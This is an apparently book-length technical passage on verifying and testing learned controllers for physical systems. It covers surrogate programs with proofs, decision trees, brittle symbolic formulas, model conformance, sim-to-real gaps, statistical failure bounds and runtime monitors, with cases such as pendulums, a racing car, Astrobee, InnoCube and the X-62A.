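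A surrogate can control the plant better than another that imitates the network more closely. The law u = −clip(1.2x, −1, 1) differs from the network by up to 0.42, but it keeps the full region of attraction and takes any state within 5/6 of zero to zero in one step. The size of the imitation error is therefore a poor guide to safety. The engineer has to analyse the surrogate together with the plant, and the resulting proof doesn't apply to the original network.

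### Building a program together with its proof

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, combined the fitting and the proof in one loop:

1. The engineer chooses a form for the surrogate, such as a weighted sum of the state variables, and a form for the certificate, such as a polynomial of degree four.
2. The algorithm sets the weights to zero. It shifts them slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and simulates runs with both versions.
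3. It scores each version by how far its actions differ from the network's in the states it visits, with a large penalty for any unsafe state. It moves the weights towards the better version and repeats this until they settle.
4. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. Apart from its sign, this is a barrier function, so no run that starts with E ≤ 0 reaches an unsafe state.
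5. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the algorithm halves the range of starting states around one chosen start and fits a new surrogate for the smaller range.
6. If the solver succeeds, the algorithm stores the surrogate with its region E ≤ 0. It then picks a starting state outside all the stored regions and begins again, until the regions cover every start.

The finished program has one branch for each region. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, the first surrogate was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its region did not cover some starting states, including one near (2.25, 2), so the algorithm added a second branch, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two regions together covered all of them. In principle the loop may never finish, because the range in step 5 can keep shrinking.

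Zhu and colleagues keep the network as the main controller and add what they call a *shield*. Before each action, a monitor uses the plant model to predict the next state. If that state lies inside the proved region, the monitor allows the network's action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the state inside the region.

They tested it on 15 tasks with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks violated the safety requirement on eight tasks without the shield and on none with it. The table shows five of those eight tasks, and its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

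| Task | State variables | Branches | Network failures | Shield interventions | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

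The network is kept because the program alone, though safe, is slower, sometimes by a factor of three. On most tasks, the shield rarely has to act; on the pendulum, it replaced 65 of five million actions. On the oscillator, the network kept returning to the edge of the safe region, and about a quarter of the shield's interventions were unnecessary.

The proofs cover plants with up to 18 variables, compared with eight for the neural certificates in the previous section. This is probably because each branch is linear and so adds almost no complexity to the plant's equations.

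The network also helped find the programs. For a pendulum with a very weak motor, Zhu and colleagues failed to train a linear law directly, both by reinforcement learning and by random search. With a trained network to imitate, their algorithm quickly found a linear law that worked. They could also replace the shield without retraining the network. When they lengthened the pole of the cart-pole by 15 centimetres, a new shield took about four minutes to compute, while training networks of that size took at least 25 minutes.

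A shield that guarantees only safety can leave the system stuck, just as the repaired half-strength controller stayed safe from x = 3 but never reached zero. The shielded networks in Zhu's tests did settle, but the basic proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

The guarantee also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as sines with polynomials and use *Euler's method*, which treats the rate of change as constant during each short time step. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear plants.

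### Decision trees and linear pieces

A proof that checks the state only at separate moments can miss a brief violation between them. In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues presented the first algorithm for verifying a tree-controlled system at every moment, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*. In their trees, each branching point compares one state variable with a fixed number, and each leaf gives one action. The algorithm uses Taylor models to enclose all runs over a control period, then passes the enclosure down the tree. If the whole enclosure lies on one side of a comparison, the algorithm follows only that branch. Otherwise, it splits the enclosure in two and follows both parts.

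| Task | Nodes in tree | Actions | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 8 | Stays in its corridor and reaches the goal |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | Keeps the pole balanced for all time |
| Acrobot | 7 or 9 | 2 | Swings up to the goal height |
| Mountain car | 9 | 3 | Reaches the top within 132 steps |

The quadrotor tree imitates the network that Ivanov and colleagues verified in 2019. They had to split that proof into 16 pieces, which took up to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree in one piece, in either 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes (their paper gives both figures). In the 2025 competition, CORA verified a network for a 12-variable quadrotor in 30 seconds, so much of the tree's advantage over networks may since have disappeared.

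A disadvantage of trees is that two nearly identical states on either side of a comparison can lead to very different actions, whereas a network's output changes continuously. A verifier may therefore have to cut an enclosure that spans a comparison. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of cuts matters more than the size of the tree, because each cut can double the number of enclosures to follow. They also proved that safety over unlimited time is undecidable for tree-controlled systems, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

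An engineer can avoid imitation by training a readable controller from the start. Tian, Zhi and colleagues do this in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, also from 2023. They divide the state space into boxes. Their network rounds the state to the limits of its box and calculates the coefficients of a linear law from those limits alone, so the same law applies throughout the box. After training, the engineer reads off one law per box and discards the network, since the laws produce the same actions.

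In a two-variable example with four boxes, the law for the box where both variables are positive is roughly

a = −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂

The laws in the other boxes are similar, but they can give different actions where the boxes meet. At the origin, the action jumps between about −0.17 and −0.30, depending on the box. Tian and colleagues report verification up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, with comparable rewards. They also verified a 12-variable task over up to seven times as many steps as with earlier tools. But each added variable multiplies the number of boxes. Even with two divisions per variable, 12 variables give 4,096 boxes, each with its own law, and few people would find that many laws readable.

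### Formulas that score well and still fail

The programs and trees above come with proofs. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined surrogates whose designers had judged them by average reward alone. The paper's first task is to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The penalty at each step is the squared angle from upright plus smaller terms for speed and torque, so the best possible total is zero.

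They trained a deep network and fitted a ten-neuron network to it. They also used *symbolic regression*, an evolutionary search over combinations of arithmetic operations, to find formulas that imitate the deep network. A formula straight from this search averaged only −1,061, so they tuned the constants to increase the average reward. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed:

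a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

The training simulator moves the pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds and uses the new speed to update the angle. Cyranka and colleagues compared this with explicit Euler, which uses the old speed.

| Controller | Average reward, training simulator | Average reward, explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| Formula tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 |
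| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The published formula performs as well as the deep network in the training simulator, but its average penalty is about five times as large after a small change in the simulation's arithmetic.

To find out why, they ran an evolutionary search for the starting states with the highest total penalty over 1,000 steps. With the gradient-tuned formula, the search found runs in which the pendulum spins forever instead of stopping at the top, even in the training simulator. The motion repeats about every 1.8 seconds.

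A still simpler formula gets stuck. With the constants rounded, it is

a = −(1.07ω cos θ + 3.06 sin θ)/0.48

A run that starts 156 degrees from upright still hasn't reached the top after 50 seconds. At that angle, the formula gives a torque of about −2.5, but the motor's limit is 2. At full strength the motor contributes 6 to the pendulum's acceleration, and gravity contributes 15 sin θ, which is also about 6 at that angle. The two cancel, so the pendulum stays near that angle with its motor at the limit.

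Some of the recorded failures matter less. The worst pendulum run in the summary has a reward of −9,869.6, or −π² for each of its 1,000 steps. This is the penalty for hanging motionless at the bottom, where the formula gives no torque. Any push would start the pendulum moving, and a random test would almost never start exactly there.

The published formula's failures are more serious. Cyranka and colleagues proved that it can make the pendulum spin forever with both simulation methods at time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. At a step of 0.01 seconds, one turn takes 1.66 seconds with one method and 2.02 with the other. At 0.001, the times are 1.84 and 1.87. The two times converge as the steps shrink, so the spinning, which did not show up in the coarse training simulator, is probably a property of the pendulum itself when the controller acts very frequently.

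### Proving that a bad run exists

Rounding errors accumulate over a thousand steps, so a simulated failure might not occur in the exact equations. Cyranka and colleagues use interval arithmetic to prove that it does. They start from a tiny interval around the starting state and round every later bound outward, so the intervals always contain the exact run. The intervals widen along the way, so one 1,000-step proof needed 163 binary digits of precision, about three times the usual 53.

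This works for a finite run, but proving that a motion repeats forever takes another argument. Put all the states of one cycle into a single list X. Let G(X) collect the differences between each state and the one that the closed loop produces from the state before it, with the last state leading back to the first. (For a spinning pendulum, angles that differ by full turns count as equal.) X is a *periodic orbit* exactly when G(X) = 0. A simulation provides a list X̄ for which G is nearly zero. Now define

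T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where the matrix A approximates the inverse of the derivative of G. This is a step of Newton's method for solving equations. Suppose T maps a small ball around X̄ into itself and brings any two points in it closer together by at least a fixed factor. Then Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that T leaves exactly one point in the ball unchanged. G is zero at that point, so it is a true periodic orbit. Interval arithmetic checks the conditions with rounding errors included.

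The one-variable controller's balance point at 5 is a small example. In the upper mode, x changes by G(x) = 0.2x − 1 per step. With a guess of 5.01 and A = 4.9, T(x) = x − A·G(x) = 0.02x + 4.9, which shrinks the distance between any two points to 2% of its original size. T moves the guess by 0.0098, so an exact balance point must lie within 0.0098/(1 − 0.02) = 0.01 of the guess.

T pulls x towards 5, although the closed loop drives x away from 5. The proof therefore shows that an orbit exists, but not that nearby runs settle into it. Cyranka and colleagues argue that their orbits are stable because the search found them by simulation. In their plots for the published formula, some of 100 simulated runs settle into spinning, which supports this argument.

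### Are simpler controllers less safe?

The second task was the cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart must swing a hanging pole upright and stay on its track. Cyranka and colleagues compared a deep network, a 25-neuron network and several formulas. Counting the entries in their appendices gives these totals for both tasks:

| Proved result | Formulas | Small network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
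| Pendulum, periodic orbits | 119 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum, other bad runs | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart-pole, periodic orbits | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cart-pole, other bad runs | 90 | 30 | 0 |

These totals are weak evidence for Cyranka and colleagues' conclusion that simpler controllers have more bad runs. The researchers list at most five results per controller and simulator setting, and they tested 11 pendulum formulas against one network of each size. Some of the listed results are mirror images of others. Only five of the 119 pendulum orbits occur in the training simulator, and all five occur with the same formula.

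The search found bad runs for the deep network on the cart-pole, but the count of proven bad runs is zero because the intervals grew too quickly through the network's wide layers to prove any of them. Its four periodic orbits are harmless, since the pole only wobbles by about three degrees around upright.

The averages are better evidence. On both tasks, changing the simulation method hurt the formulas most and the deep network least, with the small network in between. On the cart-pole, the average penalty in the training simulator was 2,257 for the formula, 404 for the small network and 426 for the deep one. This penalty includes the speeds of the cart and pole, so it reflects failures that the ordinary reward misses, such as a run in which the pole stands almost perfectly upright while the cart accelerates off its track.

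The worst runs show a different pattern. The table gives the highest cart-pole penalty the search found over 2,000 steps. The second column is for runs with half the usual time step and the semi-implicit method, which uses the new speeds to update the positions.

| Controller | Training simulator | Semi-implicit method, half time step |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 29,878 | 11,204 |
| 25-neuron network | 521 | 798,442 |
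| Deep network | −227 | 396,075 |

In the training simulator, the formula's worst run is by far the worst of the three. But in the changed simulator, both networks have runs with penalties at least 35 times as high as the formula's. An engineer who chose the deep network for its better average would still need to know about its high-penalty runs.

The controllers differ in training as well as size. The deep network came directly from reinforcement learning, while the simpler controllers came from imitation, and the formulas were further tuned for average reward. No step in building the formulas penalised rare failures or checked stability. The results are therefore good evidence against deploying a formula just because it is short and scores well, but they don't show that readable controllers are inherently unsafe, since Zhu's linear branches are simpler than any of these formulas and have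 proofs.

Kohler and colleagues later compared 40,000 surrogates, but they scored each one by its average reward over 100 runs, which doesn't settle the question. A surrogate that fails from one starting state in a thousand would usually still score well. A search like Cyranka's on the same surrogates would be more informative, especially if it compared controllers of different sizes with equal average rewards.

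A readable controller's failures are easier to explain once someone has found them. A few lines of algebra show why the pendulum gets stuck, and anyone reading the published formula can see that dividing by cos θ makes the torque change abruptly when the pendulum is horizontal. An engineer can use such explanations to correct a surrogate before attempting a proof, but the proof may still fail. Schilling and colleagues tried and failed to verify a decision tree for the cart-pole swing-up.

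## Comparing predictions with observed runs

A certificate or a reachable set describes a model, and it applies to a machine only if the machine behaves like the model. Suppose the plant in the one-variable example really multiplies x by 1.3 at each step instead of 1.2. The balance point then moves from 5 to about 3.33, and the region of attraction shrinks with it. The Lyapunov function V = x² proved that every run from |x| ≤ 4 returns to zero, and that proof contains no mistake, but on this plant a run from 4 escapes:

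| Step | Model, start at 4 | Real plant, start at 4 | Model, start at 1 | Real plant, start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 4.46 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 5.81 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 12.52 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both the model and the plant settle at zero when started at 1, so a test that records only success or failure does not reveal the error. But the plant's first step ends at 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.5, which is enough to work out that the true factor is 1.3. An engineer who compares measurements with predictions can therefore find the error in a harmless test, before anyone starts the plant at 4.

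*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the *reality gap* (the difference between the simulated and real environments) from the *performance gap* (the difference in a given policy's performance between them). In the example, the reality gap is an error of 0.1 in one coefficient, while the performance gap is almost nothing for starts near zero and total for starts between 3.33 and 5. Similar scores in simulation and reality are therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

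### Two ways to define agreement

Engineers call agreement between a model and a machine *conformance*. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) gives one definition, which compares trajectories. Two trajectories conform if, for every point on either one, the other has a point after the same number of jumps that is within a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value.

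The time tolerance is needed because of the jumps. If a robot's foot lands a hundredth of a second later than predicted, then for that hundredth of a second the measured joint speeds differ from the predicted ones by the whole change at impact, even though the robot is walking almost exactly as planned. Comparing the speeds at equal times would give a large error, which a tolerance of τ = 0.01 avoids.

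Abbas and colleagues test conformance by searching for a counterexample. A program varies the starting state and the inputs, runs both the model and the machine, and looks for a case in which their outputs clearly differ. It doesn't need to see inside the machine, so the method works whether the controller is a formula or a network. Abbas and colleagues point out that much of the desired behaviour never gets written down, so testing against written requirements would miss it. A machine that stays close to a well-studied model also shares the model's unwritten good behaviour. If the two stay within ε of each other, a safety proof for the model also covers the machine, as long as the model stays more than ε away from unsafe states.

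This definition is too strict for a chaotic gait like those that Young and Pugeault measured, because two runs soon diverge even on the same machine. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) instead defines conformance relative to a task, so two systems can conform even if their trajectories are completely different. For a walking robot, the task might be to stay upright.

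The other definition compares measurements with sets. A model with some uncertainty, such as an unknown gust, predicts a reachable set for each moment. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) calls a model *reachset conformant* if every measurement in a series of tests lies inside the set that the model predicts for that test and moment. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the machine, provided that it holds for every possible test. A finite series of tests can't establish this, although a single measurement outside the predicted set is enough to refute it.

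Reachset conformance also checks each moment separately. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum hanging at rest. An unknown disturbance moves it by a small angle a to the left or the right, and it stays there for the next measurement. The predicted set is {−a, a} at both measurements, so a recording that goes from a to −a passes the test, although no run of the model does this. Reachset conformance is enough for a requirement like "never touch the wall", but a requirement about the order of events needs *trace conformance*, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each whole recording.

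### Widening a model until it fits the data

Lützow and colleagues keep the equations of an engineer's existing model. The engineer lists the ways in which reality may deviate from it, such as errors in the starting state, disturbances to the motion and noise in the sensors. A linear program then finds the smallest bounds on these deviations for which the model covers every recorded run. A reachability program can use these bounds directly.

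The widened model covers a new run with a probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1), averaged over possible recordings, where d is the number of adjustable deviations and n is the number of recorded runs. For a pendulum with d = 5 and n = 500, this is 99%. With confidence above 99.9999%, the model built from a single set of 500 runs covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

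These bounds were tested on a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the model assumed. The coverage fell below the guaranteed level in five of 2,400 repetitions. The guarantee was made at 99% confidence, so up to 24 such cases would have been acceptable. The method was also applied to recordings from a real industrial robot arm.

The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A new learned policy can break this assumption by taking the machine to states that the old one never visited. For the one-variable plant, suppose the engineer adds an unknown push w to the model, x' = 1.2x + u + w, and tests the real plant only from states between −1 and 1. The missing 0.1x is never more than 0.1 there, so |w| ≤ 0.1 covers every measurement. If that push always acts outward, the balance point moves from 5 to 4.5, and the engineer would conclude that all starts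 below 4.5 are safe, when the true limit is 3.33. If the engineer makes the factor 1.2 uncertain instead of adding a push, the same tests give the correct limit.

A *simulation-gap function* gives a separate bound for each state and action. For the one-variable plant it would be 0.1|x|, which leads to the correct limit. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, fit such a function with a neural network and guarantee it for the whole state space, including states without data. They measured the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, for a wheeled robot and a pendulum, so the bound does not cover any difference between the detailed simulator and the real machine. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to plants with random disturbances and gives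 a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

Machines that make contact need a bound for each mode as well. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) adjusts a hybrid model's parameters and its uncertainty within each mode and at each transition until the predicted sets are as small as possible while still enclosing the real robot's measurements. However, the model uses linear equations within each mode, and a walking robot's equations are nonlinear.

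### Two pendulum policies in the laboratory

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the training model matters. The policy had to balance a pendulum hinged to a real cart while keeping the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track. They trained two networks, each with a layer of 36 neurons followed by a layer of 10. One learned on a detailed model of the equipment, and the other on a model that was linearised around the upright position and left out friction and some of the rotational energy.

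Training ended when a policy could balance the simulated pendulum for nearly all of a 20-second run, and both policies reached this standard. The policy from the linear model also balanced the pendulum in a simulation of the detailed model, and its motion there looked much the same. The only warning sign was that the cart swung slightly past the 0.2-metre limit.

Xu and Tran then recorded five laboratory runs with each policy, beginning with the pendulum held upright near the centre of the track. The policy from the linear model failed in three:

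- In one run, the pendulum fell within 5 seconds.
- In another, the cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds.
- In a third, the policy balanced the pendulum for almost 30 seconds while the cart drifted further and further out, and then the cart left the track.

In the remaining two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum quickly and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, although the equipment is symmetric.

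To find a cause, they calculated how strongly each of twelve physical constants affects the motion under each policy. Friction on the cart, which the linear model leaves out, ranked fifth for the policy from the linear model and ninth for the other. They conclude that the missing friction may be one of the main reasons for the failures. It can't be the only reason, because the policy still balanced the pendulum in the detailed simulation, which includes this friction. Something missing from both models probably contributed too. Xu and Tran mention noise, delays and the speed of the digital controller as general possibilities.

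They also estimated regions of attraction by running a 40-second simulation from each of 80,979 starting states. A run counted as a success if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second and the cart never exceeded its 0.2-metre limit.

| Policy trained on | Simulated plant | Successful starts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 16,318 | 20% |
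| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 | 57% |

The upper two rows show the same policy on different plants. Its successful starts fall by nearly two-fifths on the more realistic plant. The lower two rows show different policies on the same plant, where the policy from the detailed model succeeds almost three times as often as the other. Xu and Tran concentrated their sampling around starts that had already succeeded, so the percentages are not shares of any fixed region.

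Both policies could balance a pendulum that started near upright, but these simulations show that the policy from the linear model had much less room for error, which the ordinary test run had not revealed. The evidence comes from one network of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training. The laboratory counts are also small. If both policies were equally reliable, all three failures in the ten runs would occur with the policy from the linear model about one time in twelve. The shaking in its other two runs makes chance a less likely explanation.

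Engineers often can't measure the relevant constant. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that tilts a maze to roll a ball to the centre. The friction in the real maze was unknown, so the researchers ran the policy in simulation at many friction settings and looked for those at which it failed. The policy's memory layer was sensitive to changes in friction, and they had to train the policy further on the real maze.

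### The racing car in a real hallway

The pendulum policies had no proofs, but in *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared proofs with crashes for the same controllers. They used an earlier version of the racing-car problem, in which the car drives through a hallway with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. To make verification possible, they gave most of the policies 21 laser readings instead of the scanner's 1,081.

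The requirement was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway should stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. Twelve policies were trained, six with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later version designed for more stable training. Verisig proved that seven of them met the requirement. It was stopped before finishing on four others, and the program crashed on the remaining one.

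They then built the same hallway and drove the car through it ten times with each policy. They did this once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier to satisfy than the requirement in the proof. Sorting the published results by algorithm and by verdict gives these crash counts:

| Policies | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, unmodified hallway |
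|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All (12) | 11 of 120 | 44 of 120 |

The main cause was the laser scanner. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner receives no echo and registers a wall as open space. The proofs relied on a model in which every ray returns the true distance. Covering the shiny surfaces removed most of these faults, but the rest still caused crashes.

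With the hallway's surfaces covered so that it resembled the model, policies proved safe crashed in 6 of 70 runs and the others in 5 of 50. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in these conditions, but about nine runs in ten were safe whether or not the policy had a proof. Part of the reason could be that a policy without a proof may still be safe. In the unmodified hallway, the algorithm used to train a policy predicted crashes far better than whether the policy had a proof.

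The difficulty of each proof was more informative. Verisig could split the starting range into 0.5-centimetre pieces for the TD3 policies it verified, but the two proved DDPG policies needed 0.2-centimetre pieces because they were more sensitive to small changes in the readings. Those two DDPG policies crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the unmodified hallway. An engineer should therefore keep the details of a successful proof, since a policy that barely passes with a perfect sensor may do badly with a faulty one.

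Once the researchers knew the fault, they reproduced it by simulating four of the policies with five rays missing around the turn. The policies were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. In ten real runs each, they had been safe 0, 4, 9 and 9 times, so the corrected simulation ranked them in roughly the right order. The researchers then tried to train a policy that could cope with missing rays, but didn't succeed with the algorithms they had.

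### Policies tested in space

More recently, researchers have tested learned controllers in orbit, where engineers can't easily repair a failed machine. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard motion controller of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Their learned policy has two layers of 64 neurons and sets the force and torque on the robot.

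The researchers didn't know whether the robot would be carrying a payload, so they gradually increased the variation in its mass during training, along with the distance and direction of the goal. The policy that later flew came within 0.1 metres and 20 degrees of the goal in 92% of simulated trials. A policy trained without the gradual increase did so in less than 10%. In NASA's own simulator, the standard controller oscillated when the robot was 7 kilograms lighter than expected, which left it with less than a quarter of its normal mass.

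*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025), from the same project, sets out the order of the tests. The policy went from the training simulator to NASA's simulator, then to a granite table where the robot floats on air and moves only in a plane, and finally to the station. If results disagreed, the engineers could go back and retrain the policy. On the station, Astrobee had to move half a metre away from its dock. It stopped short of the target but within the accepted margin.

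*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy used to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. The policy reads the satellite's attitude and rotation once per second and sets the torque of three spinning wheels. During training, the simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%. The researchers compared the policy's runs in orbit with its simulated runs and with runs of the satellite's hand-designed controller on the same manoeuvres. They report that the policy pointed the satellite reliably in repeated manoeuvres.

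The InnoCube comparison is a good test of whether a simulator can produce a policy that works in orbit. It is a weaker test of which controller is better, because the engineers who tuned the hand-designed one had only modest pointing requirements to meet. InnoCube also cannot accurately measure its absolute direction, so the comparison relies on its rotation sensors alone, and any drift in those sensors will not appear in either controller's recorded error.

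### How much failure-free runs can prove

Neither space test included enough runs for us to learn much about rare failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the largest p still reasonably compatible with N successes. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/N once N is more than a few dozen.

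| Runs without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Five good laboratory runs, like those of Xu and Tran's better policy, are thus compatible with a policy that fails almost half the time. Ten thousand runs without failure lower the bound to 0.0003. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N. Aviation authorities generally want no more than about one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

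The formula is a special case of Lützow and colleagues' guarantee, with one adjustable number instead of several, and it needs the same assumption about the distribution. On the one-variable plant with the true factor of 1.3, no run that starts between −3 and 3 fails. If the starts are spread evenly between −4 and 4, one run in six fails. The failure rate therefore depends on the distribution of starts as well as the controller.

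The runs must also be independent. A hundred runs in one afternoon share the same battery, floor and lighting, so they may contain much less information than a hundred runs on different days.

Simulated runs are easy to collect, but they can only bound the failure rate in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few real trials to correct the simulated result. Suppose a policy succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated trials. An engineer repeats 100 of these trials on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 91 of them, compared with 95 in simulation. The simulator overestimated success by 4 percentage points on these trials, so the corrected estimate is 92%. If the simulator and the robot usually agree on individual trials, this estimate is more precise than one from the 100 real trials alone. If they often disagree, the simulations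 don't improve the estimate, and the paper includes such a case.

Each bound also applies to only one fixed policy, so the old policy's record doesn't count after retraining. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a statistical test for a long series of updates. A trusted baseline controller keeps running the real machine, and each new policy must pass the test on the baseline's recorded runs before anyone deploys it. The test uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. It remains valid however often the engineer looks at the results and over any number of updates.

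A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the simulator is used only for training, but it does increase the amount of real data required. Importance sampling works only if the baseline sometimes takes the actions that the new policy is likely to take. A new policy that behaves very differently from the baseline would be hard to test this way, and engineers often most want to try such policies.

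### Monitors that hand over control

An engineer can use a *runtime monitor* instead of trying to establish beforehand that a policy will never fail. The monitor checks the policy as it runs and switches to a simpler backup controller before a failure occurs. The shield that Zhu and colleagues built from linear laws is one such monitor.

In the one-variable example, the engineer's law can serve as the backup for the half-strength network. The monitor keeps the network in control as long as the model predicts that |x| will stay within 4. Starting at 3, x grows to 3.99 in six steps under the network. The network's next action would take x to 4.29, so the monitor switches to the engineer's law, which brings x down to 3.79.

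If the monitor then returned control immediately, the network would push x back up and the two controllers would alternate forever. The monitor therefore needs a rule for when to return control, such as waiting until |x| is below 2. The engineer's law brings |x| below 2 five steps later, and the network can then bring x to zero on its own.

The proof covers the backup and the handover but not the policy. It would still hold if the network's actions were random numbers, because the monitor would still keep |x| within 4. Monitors therefore suit networks that are too large to verify, but the proof gives no assurance that the policy is good. If the policy is poor, the monitor may keep it switched off most of the time, and the machine then performs only as well as its backup.

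In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) provide the proof behind such a monitor for a car on a highway. They prove that the car never hits the car ahead or behind in its lane, for a trip of any length, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The proof covers a single lane, so changing lanes would need more work. While writing the proof, they found that the simulator supplied for training didn't match its own written specification. They tried to fix the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the simulator. A policy trained in that simulator could have learned from physics that the specification ruled out.

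The backup must be able to bring the machine to a safe state. On the InnoCube satellite, a monitor called the Safety Cage compares measurements with fixed limits. If a value falls outside them, it immediately switches off the learned policy and leaves the satellite idle. This simple backup is sensible because a satellite can drift for a while without harm. A walking robot mid-step or an aircraft close to the ground has no safe idle state, so its backup must be a controller that can recover from whatever state the policy has left it in.

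Aircraft tests have used human pilots as the backup. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but according to DARPA they didn't need to during the dogfights. DARPA reports 21 test flights in all. Even 21 perfect flights with one fixed controller would only put the failure rate below about 13%, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the programme. The flights show that such tests can be run safely with a pilot as the backup, but not how reliable the agents would be without one.

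Manganaris and colleagues describe runtime monitoring as less formal than full verification but practical. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, they expect the most feasible methods to be those that check a system as it runs and give probabilistic guarantees over short periods. That seems right, as long as engineers remember that a monitor also depends on sensors and a model. If the racing car's monitor had used the same laser scanner as the policy, a deflected ray would have caused both to miss the wall.

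An error in the model can make a monitor fail just as quickly. Suppose the half-strength network starts at 3 on the plant whose true factor is 1.3. The monitor predicts 3.1 for the next step, which is within its limit of 4, and allows the action. The real plant goes to 3.4, which is beyond 3.33, so the backup can no longer bring it back. If the plant had passed through x = 1 earlier, the monitor would have predicted 0.7 and measured 0.8. A monitor that also checks conformance would have raised an alarm then, in time for the engineer to correct the factor and lower the limit to 3.
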